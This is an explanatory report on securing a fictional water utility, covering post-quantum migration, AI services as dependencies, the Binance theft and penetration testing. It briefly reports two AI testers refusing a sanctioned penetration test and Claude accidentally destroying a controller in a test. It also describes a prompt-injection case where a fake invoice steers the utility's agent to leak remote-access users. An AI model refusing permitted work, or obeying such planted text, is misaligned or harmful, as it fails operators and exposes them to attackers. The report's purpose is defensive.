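Lattice cryptography is newer than RSA, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" about its long-run mathematics after the November papers. In a hybrid deployment, the two ends of a connection agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the key that encrypts the traffic, so an attacker has to break both algorithms to read it.

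If elliptic curves had a 20% chance of failing over the next decade and ML-KEM a 5% chance, the chance of both failing would be 1%, assuming the failures were independent. They may be correlated, because an AI model that is good at the mathematics behind one is probably good at the mathematics behind the other.

Using old and new signatures together adds protection only if the equipment requires both. A controller that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker of the two. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) summarises the NCSC's view that migration takes at least two steps, adding the new algorithms and then withdrawing the old. An operator that stops after the first step protects its traffic from people who record it to decrypt later, but its controllers remain exposed to forged signatures.

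### Making the next change easier

The NCSC defines cryptographic agility as the ability to adopt new algorithms and drop weak ones without disrupting operations. To be agile, a system needs a protocol that lets the two ends negotiate the algorithm, and enough spare memory and processing power to run a larger one. TLS 1.3 is the only version of TLS that supports post-quantum algorithms, so any server running an earlier version needs an upgrade before it can use them.

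Post-quantum signatures can be a problem in industrial plants because they are larger. An ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, while a common elliptic curve signature takes 64. An old radio link that carries 9,600 bits a second takes two to four seconds to send an ML-DSA signature, compared with a twentieth of a second for the elliptic curve one. The longer delay is tolerable for a firmware update but not for every command to a pump.

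Even when equipment can switch to a new signature algorithm, its maker has to send the update before attackers can break the old one. The update is signed with the old algorithm, so once attackers can forge that signature, the controller can't distinguish the maker's update from theirs.

New purchases are the cheapest place to start, since a controller bought in 2027 may still be running in 2047. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, includes firmware signatures that rely only on hash functions, not on factoring or lattices. These signatures suit devices whose algorithm can't be changed later.

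### Current deadlines

| Who | What | By |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal high-value and high-impact systems | Key agreement | 2030 |
| US federal high-value and high-impact systems | Signatures | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Inventory and first plan | 2028 |
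| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| UK organisations | Everything | 2035 |

Matishak and Martin report that the three federal dates come from an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, but Otto reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. The account with separate dates is more detailed and probably right, which would make 2030 the first of the three dates.

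None of the US dates binds a town's water department. The British ones cover operators of critical infrastructure, but NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* calls them indicative. Whitehouse now says they "aren't optional", though NCSC has not moved any of them earlier.

R Street warns against reading the NSA's use of "immediately" as an order to finish the post-quantum migration at once. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, an organisation can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authority that signs them. Products are also scarce. As of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the security certification that US federal buyers look for.

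The NCSC expects small organisations to make most of the move to post-quantum cryptography through ordinary supplier updates, and about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. These updates will probably cover the fictional utility's e-mail and billing, but not its controllers.

### Equipment that nobody can update

*NSA Says Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography Now*, by Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial systems, treats the long life of operational technology (OT) equipment as a planning problem. Some controllers store the public key they trust in memory that cannot be updated, and some manufacturers have gone out of business. The NSA accepts that replacing the hardware may be the only solution.

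Until then, the operator can put a dedicated encryption device in front of the old controller at each pumping station. The device can run a hybrid connection to the control room, while the controller communicates only with the device. Like a firewall, the device is easy to update. If there are only a few stations, engineers can also install the same secret key at both ends by hand. This avoids public-key cryptography, but someone who steals a device may get its key. None of this helps against an attacker who is already behind the device, for instance through the forgotten modem.

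The device can't detect forged firmware either. The utility can get the file's hash from the maker by a second route, such as a phone call to a known engineer, and check the file against it before installing. Controllers with a key switch should stay in run mode except during updates.

Water meters are harder to protect, because a utility may have 20,000 of them and can't fit a device in front of each. If the meters only report usage, an attacker who forges their firmware can corrupt the bills, which have a damage weight of 1. If they also have remote shut-off valves, the attacker could cut off water to thousands of homes, and the meters belong near the top of the list. The utility would then have to disconnect the valve motors by hand, probably starting with hospitals and care homes, because forged firmware could turn valves back on if they were disabled only in software.

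## AI systems as dependencies

The fictional utility's first list of dependencies left out AI services. Suppose it now uses a service that forecasts the next day's water demand and suggests a pumping schedule, and an AI agent that reads maintenance e-mails, alarms and manuals and drafts work orders. The integrator's engineers also use an AI coding assistant when they program the utility's controllers. These tools save a small staff a lot of time, but each relies on companies and data that the utility doesn't control.

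### Where operators use AI

Some of these uses are older than chatbots. According to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade. Electricity companies have long used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to analyse readings from meters and power plants. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* also lists demand forecasting, traffic routing and intrusion detection. In a 2025 survey that ARI cites, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day.

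CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Some modern controllers run small models that detect abnormal readings locally. In control rooms, models detect early signs of equipment failure or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Language models are mostly used in the office, on data exported from the plant.

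AI may not stay in supporting roles. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters are moving AI from these roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Boards and investors are pushing for this, which shortens testing and weakens the scrutiny of new vendors. Dragos sells security for such plants, so it benefits from the concern, and Lee does not say how many plants have put AI in the control loop.

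### What an AI tool brings with it

| Dependency | Example at the utility | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the agent | A new version reads the same e-mail differently |
| Provider | The company that hosts the model | It has an outage, goes bankrupt or closes the account |
| Data | Five years of demand readings | A faulty sensor or an attacker corrupts them |
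| Plug-in tools | Connectors to e-mail and work orders | A bad update compromises a connector |
| Credentials | The agent's own logins | A thief uses them, or tricks the agent into using them |

Each row belongs in the utility's register of suppliers and access. The coding assistant is easy to miss because the integrator pays for it.

### When the provider stops

A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. The utility can reuse yesterday's pumping schedule and write its own work orders for a day or two. If the model adjusted the pumps every few seconds, even a short outage could matter. CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for some control tasks even when it is working.

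Providers can also withdraw a model permanently. Lee expects a market correction in AI, and Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) suggests asking vendors what happens to the operator's data and service if the vendor goes bankrupt or is acquired. The correction is only a prediction, but providers also retire old models when the market is strong.

A second provider helps only if it is independent of the first. A few companies build the models that others resell, so two products with different names may fail at the same time. The utility would also have to test the second model in advance on its own forecasts and e-mails. For forecasting, a small open-weight model on the utility's own computer might be a better backup, since nobody can withdraw it.

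The agencies advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. A utility that has just taken its controllers offline should probably not buy such devices.

### When the model is wrong

The forecasting service learned from past demand, so if a bottling plant opens in the town, the forecasts may be too low until the service learns the new pattern, a problem engineers call drift. A float switch that starts the pump when the tank runs low would keep the water flowing even if the forecasts are too low.

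Language models also sometimes invent plausible facts. The agencies conclude that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, which weakens the argument from unreliability. But it is still hard to find out why a model made a particular decision, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

Small error rates can cause trouble if the model makes many decisions. Suppose an anomaly detector at a plant checks 50 sensors every minute, or 72,000 readings a day, and wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1% of them. Staff would get 72 false alarms a day. If the plant has one real fault a week, that is about 500 false alarms for each real fault, and staff would soon stop checking the alarms.

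Misses do more harm than false alarms, especially when people stop checking for themselves. The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk they list in the example is replacing parts too early. A worse risk is that the model misses a failure after the maintenance crew has cut back its own inspections.

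OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI to check the firmware of its bitcoin wallets. The review missed a flaw in how two components interacted, and thieves exploited it. Human reviewers might have missed the flaw too, so the incident mainly shows that a clean AI review does not prove code is safe.

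### When an attacker steers the agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as an e-mail, a manual or a web page. For example, an attacker could send a utility what looks like a supplier's invoice, with a line instructing the utility's AI agent to reply with a list of everyone who has remote access. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent uses its own to get the list.

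The utility can tell the agent to ignore instructions in e-mails, and developers train models to resist them. Both measures make the attack harder but still possible, and an attacker can keep trying, as in the CAISI test. If the agent can't send e-mail to outsiders, it can't leak the list that way, however many times the attacker tries.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from the company's own report:

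- In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were.
- In September, another engineer took part in interviews for a job that didn't exist and downloaded a "coding test" that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
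- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. They emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a day after the theft, reported no sign that any wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need the keys, because they could get the withdrawals approved by a service that was allowed to use the keys. Attackers can exploit an AI agent's permissions in the same way.

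The attackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have given the AI tool orders directly in his name rather than hiding them in a document (prompt injection). An operator should plan for both methods, and limiting what the tool can do helps against either.

Binance had earlier sought AI tools under its own control, partly to stop staff from pasting confidential data into public chatbots. It is unclear whether the hijacked tool was one of these. Keeping AI in-house can protect data from an outside provider, but it does little to stop a thief who already has access to the company's systems.

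### How much AI mattered

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, were classic ones that didn't require an AI model.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) puts more blame on the rush to adopt AI, because the first engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. This argument is less convincing, because an advertisement for any popular developer tool could have worked, and Binance caught that infection.

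Others blame the attackers' use of AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI is making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may be true in general, but it is not evidence about this case. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed the money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents were deciding how to move it. But this is weak evidence about whether the attackers used AI in the break-in.

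Segal's account fits the known facts best, though the AI tool may not have been essential. The attackers had already compromised two computers by ordinary means and could probably have reached two more with another trick. The tool may have saved them weeks, or spared them the risk that the next engineer would become suspicious.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its job requires. The utility's agent should have its own account, because an engineer's login would let it do everything the engineer can. The table shows how much this choice changes the access reach score introduced earlier.

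| What the agent may do | What an attacker who steers it could affect | Access reach (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Read copies of plant data and draft work orders | Nothing directly | 0 |
| Also switch off leak alarms | Leak alarms | 3 |
| Also send commands to the pumping controllers | Leak alarms, pumping | 13 |
| Also send commands to the dosing controllers | Leak alarms, pumping, dosing | 23 |

The first row is enough for most of what the utility wants. The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant. The one-way gateway already does this. Staff then read the AI's suggestions and enter any changes themselves.

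An attacker could still use an agent that scores 0 to give staff bad advice. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the machine. Human approval adds little protection if the approver sees only the agent's own explanation or has to review 200 requests a day. Approval should cover a short list of actions, such as changing a set point, opening a remote connection or installing software.

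If the utility does let a model change set points, ordinary software outside the model should reject values beyond fixed limits. The software needs an absolute maximum even if it also limits the size of each change, because a model allowed to raise the dose by 10% at a time can more than double it in eight steps.

Logs should record what the agent read, what it did and who approved it, and the agent should not be able to edit them. After a prompt injection, the record of what the agent read may be the only way to find the document that contained it. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Better-run companies are more likely to have good monitoring, so monitoring probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

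The utility also has to stay able to work without AI. When it buys the forecasting service, the failure loss is 0 because the staff still know how to schedule the pumps. If nobody remembers how five years later, the failure loss could be 10. Running one shift a month without the service would maintain the skill at little cost.

### What the limits cost in speed

AI can read every log entry as it arrives, which no small utility's staff can do. Waiting for a person to respond gives up part of that advantage. In the Booz Allen test, reaching the control network took minutes. An engineer on call at 3 a.m. might need longer than that just to log in.

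One option is to let the agent close connections but never open them. Suppose that cutting off the integrator for an hour costs $500 and a successful intrusion costs $1 million. If cutting the connection would stop the intrusion and waiting would not, acting at once is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.05%. If the agent had to shut off the town's water, at a cost of $100,000, that chance would need to exceed 10%. These figures are invented, but most operators would find a similar gap between the two kinds of action.

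An attacker could set off false alarms to keep the integrator locked out. The utility can tolerate this for a while because its controllers keep running without outside connections. A hospital that depends on a cloud service for patient records might not be able to, so it should be more cautious about automating lockouts.

Human approval is impractical for some control tasks. A battery farm, for example, may earn its money by responding to the grid within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each command. Protection then has to come from fixed limits in the equipment that the AI can't change, such as a maximum charging rate and a temperature cut-out. Attackers are already interested in these systems. Lee says that a group called ELECTRUM attacked renewable energy management systems in Poland in December 2025.

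Much of the benefit of AI doesn't require dangerous permissions. Binance says that AI drives 57% of its fraud controls and that its AI features saved users from $10.53 billion in potential losses (The Block, *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses*). The savings figure is Binance's own estimate and may be too high. But software can detect fake payment receipts without controlling engineers' computers, so Binance could have restricted its internal tool without giving up those savings.

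### Planning beyond one operator

In the Carnegie Endowment's resilience agenda of December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues compare AI to the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s and have struggled to secure. They want governments and companies to manage AI's risks now, using established practices for new technology, before reversing course becomes too expensive. They also expect AI to replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

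The argument about timing is strongest for staff, because a utility can cancel an AI subscription in an afternoon but would need years to replace experienced operators. The argument is weaker for tools that only give advice, provided that people keep practising without them.

The agenda also stresses that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. A power company that needed an AI service to restart the grid could be stuck if the service's data centre had no power until the grid was back. Plans for restoring service should therefore work without AI, or with a model that runs on the operator's own backup power. *From Code to Concrete*, by Kolasky, who also co-wrote the agenda, calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on.

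ARI proposes that the US president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16. It applies four tests that CISA developed:

1. The sector's assets and systems provide a common function.
2. Disrupting them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage the risks adequately.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

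ARI's proposed AI sector would include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would give the sector a lead agency, channels for sharing threat information and its own security standards. ARI argues that no company can defend against these threats alone, because a vulnerability in one model can spread to everything built on it.

The case for the fourth test has weakened. Designation works mainly through cooperation between companies and government, and that cooperation is harder now that the legal framework for confidential talks has ended and CISA has less capacity. ARI also wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which would depend less on voluntary cooperation.

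How much harm the loss of an AI model would cause depends partly on how operators use it. Losing a major model for a week would be debilitating if thousands of utilities used it to run their pumps, but only a nuisance if they used it for paperwork. Designating the AI companies would not show how operators use their models. Somebody would have to collect the operators' own records of where they use AI, much as the EU collects banks' registers of technology suppliers.

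## Testing whether the protection holds

An operator that has disconnected its controllers and limited its suppliers' access still needs to test whether the changes work. It can fill in a questionnaire, pay people to try to break in, or practise for a crisis, but a badly exposed operator can do well on any one of these.

| Assessment | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control checklist | Whether the operator has the recommended measures | Whether they stop an attack |
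| Attack test | Whether one team got in, and who noticed | Routes the team didn't try |
| Stress test or exercise | Whether people make good decisions in a crisis | Whether the equipment does what they expect |
| Recovery drill | How long it takes to restore a service | How the attacker got in |

### Checklists

Many British regulators use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), written by the NCSC. According to Shelby, version 4.0 has four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting their impact. These are divided into 14 principles and 41 outcomes. An assessor compares the operator with indicators of good practice and marks each outcome "achieved", "partially achieved" or "not achieved". Each sector's regulator sets a profile, which lists the outcomes it expects and how fully operators must achieve them. HTN's *Four updates to Cyber Assessment Framework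 focus on AI cyber risks* (2025) explains that the 2025 version added material on attackers' methods, software maintenance, threat detection and AI-related risks.

CISA's Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals are a shorter, voluntary list for US operators, including small ones.

Checklists cover things that no attack test would reveal, such as whether a senior manager is responsible for cyber risk, and a small utility can fill one in itself. But an assessor could give the fictional utility good marks for its firewall, logs and patching schedule even though the monitoring server can still command the dosing pumps. A total score makes this worse, because 40 good marks can hide the one bad mark that matters. The assessor should also take each of the operator's worst events and ask which of the 41 outcomes would stop it.

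### Threat-led tests

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an organisation's systems. A threat-led test is a longer version in which they imitate the groups most likely to attack that organisation. TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for these tests. DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, requires the most important financial firms to undergo one at least every three years, and around 80 banking groups have been notified, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

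The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) and the EU regulation on the tests, published on EUR-Lex, describe the process:

1. The bank forms a small control team, chooses which critical functions to test and keeps the test secret from everyone else.
2. An outside company studies the bank and its likely attackers, usually for about four weeks, and writes attack scenarios.
3. A red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags. The blue team, the staff who defend the bank, don't know that it is a test.
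4. Both teams write reports and replay the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access, known as a leg-up. Without leg-ups, a bank with strong outer defenses would learn little about what an intruder could do inside its systems.

The tests are still gentler than a real attack because contracts forbid the testers from bribing or threatening employees or endangering critical services. At the end, the ECB certifies that the bank carried out the test properly, not that it kept the testers out.

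Firms that share a technology supplier can also pool their tests, but the ECB expects to allow this only in exceptional cases. Water utilities could do the same. If the fictional integrator's 40 customers split the cost of testing its remote access, at an invented price of $200,000, each would pay $5,000. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill doesn't require such tests, but Shelby expects the codes of practice that follow it to require them.

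### What the tests find

CBEST is the British equivalent of TIBER-EU. In 13 tests in 2025, testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and shared folders, poorly divided networks, and help desks that did little to verify callers. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, tricked staff or a malicious insider.

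The previous year's report also found gaps in basic defences (Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*). The tested firms probably differ from year to year, so the repeated findings don't show that firms ignored earlier results. But these are among the country's most important financial firms, and a water company with a much smaller budget is unlikely to do better.

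The same firms rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in every area. The two results are compatible, because using threat intelligence is only part of keeping intruders out. Still, the difference between them is a reason to be careful with checklists that operators fill in themselves.

CISA's red team broke into both a water facility and a government organisation in tests. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). One facility's result doesn't support the headline's claim about the whole water sector, but the comparison does suggest that an operator can survive a break-in if somebody responds to the alerts.

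### AI agents as testers

The best comparison of AI and human testers on a live network is already a year old. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. The researchers scored each finding for difficulty and severity.

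| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Place among 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 1 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 82% | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 7 | $18 |

According to the paper's summary, ARTEMIS placed second and some versions of it cost $18 an hour. The version that placed second was a different one, which cost about as much as hiring a person.

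The professionals and the AI system, ARTEMIS, missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS missed that route because it was bad at using graphical screens. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. Industrial plants have a lot of equipment that old.

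The professionals found 49 different flaws between them. The best found 13, and most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports, so a single tester could easily miss three-quarters of the flaws. That supports the Bank of England's advice to change testing companies between tests.

Two of the other agents found nothing because they refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal. An operator that sees only a final report with no findings might mistake a refusal for good security.

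The models in the study were much weaker than today's. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Each tester had about ten hours.

Later work suggests that an operator should give an AI tester a specific target, such as the dosing controllers, and run it many times. In a trial by the security company Wiz (*AI Agents vs Humans*), agents without a defined starting point scattered their efforts, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as it did for agents that had one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that results varied widely between runs and that agents missed hidden ways in.

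The testing agent is also a new dependency, because it collects passwords and a map of the network as it works. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) argues that these agents need protection for their models, their stored memory and the tools they run. A malicious page on the network could steer the agent through prompt injection. In the university study, a researcher watched every session and could stop the agent by ending the program, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection.

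### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and they all fail. Then, with 95% confidence,

chance of success per attempt < about 3 ÷ n

If 300 test attacks in a row fail, the chance that any single attempt succeeds is probably below 1%. But if that chance is just below 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in. A clean test therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who tries as often as the tester did. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 5,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of getting in, the tester would need about 142,000 failures in a row.

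Attack tests are good at finding holes but bad at proving that there are none. An engineer can confirm a real barrier, such as a missing cable, with far less effort by inspecting it.

### Assumptions for AI attackers

In May 2026 Britain's financial authorities said that AI models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. In a joint statement published by the FCA, they asked firms to fix flaws faster and to be ready to contain attacks and recover from them, and said they were introducing no new expectations. The list of controls can reasonably stay the same, but testers should change the numerical thresholds used to judge them.

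The left-hand column below is a rough picture of an ordinary test, and the right-hand column uses results from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Ordinary test | Test for AI attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | What a small team can make | Thousands |
| Time from the network's edge to the controllers | Days | About 16 minutes |
| Time from a published fix to an exploit | Weeks | A day |
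| Time to install the fix | Whatever the policy promises | What the records show, often months |
| Unknown flaws | None | One in any product on the route |

The assessor then checks whether each of the worst events is still blocked. An alert counts only if a person or an automatic rule would act on it within those 16 minutes. A password counts as a delay. To allow for unknown flaws, the assessor assumes that the attacker controls each product on the route, one at a time.

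### The monitoring server before and after

The assessor at the fictional utility starts with the logging library. The attacker has found an unknown flaw in it and controls the monitoring server, and the assessor must work out whether the attacker can reach the pumps or the dosing equipment. That depends on what stops the server from commanding the controllers.

| Set-up | Access reach on paper (of 24) | Result with the attacker in control of the server |
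|---|---|---|
| Server can command the controllers | 23 | Fails: one command is enough |
| Commands switched off in the server's own settings | 3 | Fails: the attacker switches them back on |
| Controllers told to reject the server's commands | 3 | Uncertain: the attacker can fake another computer's address or exploit a flaw in the controller |
| One-way gateway | 3 | Blocked, if there is no other connection |

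The last three set-ups look the same on paper, and all of them might pass an ordinary test. Only the gateway clearly blocks the attack, because the others depend on software the attacker may control.

The worst events are still possible by other routes. When the assessor repeats the exercise with the integrator's login and then with the identity service, each still gives access to both the pumps and the dosing. Blocking every known route to the dosing also requires the separate logins and the separate dosing network recommended earlier.

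The assessor should then assume that an unknown route exists anyway, perhaps through the modem in the pumping station. The result then depends on the size of the dosing pump and on the independent chlorine sensor. Staff can test the sensor during planned maintenance by giving it a sample with too little chlorine and seeing whether the relay trips. The whole assessment requires an accurate diagram, an engineer and perhaps two days, but no hacking.

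### Testing without breaking the plant

Letting testers into live systems is risky, even for banks. The ECB lists system crashes, damage to production systems and lost data among the possible results. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can slow services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. At a waterworks, the same accident could stop the pumps. Claude accidentally destroyed a controller in the Forescout test, and Sabin notes that many operators can't tolerate the disruption that testing might cause.

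Testers can attack the live office network, then stop at the boundary of the plant. They can answer most of the remaining questions with other methods.

| Question | Safer method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Can the office reach the controllers? | Read the firewall and switch settings, and trace the cables | A connection missing from the records |
| Could an intruder take over a controller? | Attack a spare of the same model, with the same firmware and settings | Faults peculiar to one site |
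| Would the monitoring notice? | Feed it recorded traffic with suspicious commands added | Whether anyone is awake to respond |
| Do the physical limits work? | Trip the switches by hand during a planned shutdown | Wear after the test |

The isolated Booz Allen laboratory that Townsend describes is a large version of the spare controller on a bench. A replica also allows comparisons that are impossible on a working plant. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran AI attackers against simulated networks with no defence, then added AI defenders at a choke point, on each machine, or as a single agent in charge of all the machines. A small utility can't afford a copy of its whole plant, but it may already have a spare controller, and the integrator could keep a test bench for all 40 customers.

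### Stress tests and recovery drills

A cyber stress test assumes that an attack has succeeded. In 2024 the ECB put 109 banks through a scenario in which every preventive measure failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had response and recovery plans, but the ECB saw room for improvement (Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*).

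Denmark's regulators ran a joint test in 2026 on the principle that "disruptions will happen" (Danish Financial Supervisory Authority, *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks*, 2026). In their scenario, the attack corrupted data instead of taking systems offline (GRC Report, *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures*). Corrupted data is harder to recover from than an outage because staff have to decide which records they can still trust. A waterworks would have the same problem if its controllers came back on and nobody knew whether their programs were genuine.

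Discussing such a scenario can reveal that two managers each thought the other would decide when to disconnect the plant, but it takes a drill to show that the backup loads. Suppose the utility's tank holds 14 hours of water, and in a drill one engineer needs six hours to wipe a controller, load a program from an offline copy and check it. Restoring all eight controllers would take that engineer 48 hours. The utility should start with the two that run the main pumps, which would take 12 hours and leave only two to spare. It could gain time by preparing spare controllers in advance or running the pumps by hand.

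At least one drill should take place without the integrator, whose engineers may be busy elsewhere.

### National exercises

A single utility can't practise on its own for an attack on hundreds of utilities. In the United States, CISA runs an exercise called Cyber Storm every two years. In a national emergency, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the federal agencies together. Faulhaber, writing for CSIS, points out that CISA is supposed to coordinate the response but has no clear power to direct other agencies.

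He proposes giving the group a physical operations centre, because the attack might disrupt the networks its members would otherwise use to communicate. The centre would include people from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments. He also wants a lead agency with more authority, more companies in the exercises, and free sharing of threat information, since some of the sharing centres now charge membership fees.

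The operations centre is a good idea because it removes a dependency that the attack could break. It would do less for small water systems, which have nobody to send to it, and it relies on a weakened CISA. An exercise would help small utilities more if it tested whether the country has enough spare controllers, engineers and water tankers for 40 towns at once. The exercise could have the towns request them instead of asking officials to estimate.

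### When a stronger model comes out

A serious objection to this testing is that the next model may get past defences that stopped the last one. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. The improvement can also be abrupt, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. A company with a similar network could have passed a test with Sol and been vulnerable to Astra a few months later. Under DORA, it might not have to test again for three years.

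An operator with a replica could repeat the test with each major new model, since ten runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total $1,680. This is worth doing, but the results will always lag behind the newest models, because attackers may get a new model on the same day and AI companies have stronger ones that they haven't released.

Assessors can better account for improving AI models by starting the test from an assumed breach, for example by giving the attacker control of the monitoring server. The result then doesn't depend on how easily a new model could break into that server, though a better model could still make the later steps of the attack easier.

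Engineers also rely on safety margins, such as building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Here the margin could be the number of separate protections that must fail before the worst happens. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one product, and that flaws in different products are independent. It then has a 0.25% chance of getting through two layers of software. If a later model has an 80% chance per product, it has a 64% chance of getting through two layers and a 51% chance of getting through three. A margin made only of software can disappear within a year or two, so at least one layer should be something no model can change remotely.

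The objection is therefore much stronger against a clean penetration test than against the one-way gateway. The gateway's result remains valid until somebody changes the wiring, so the utility should inspect the gateway again after every maintenance visit.
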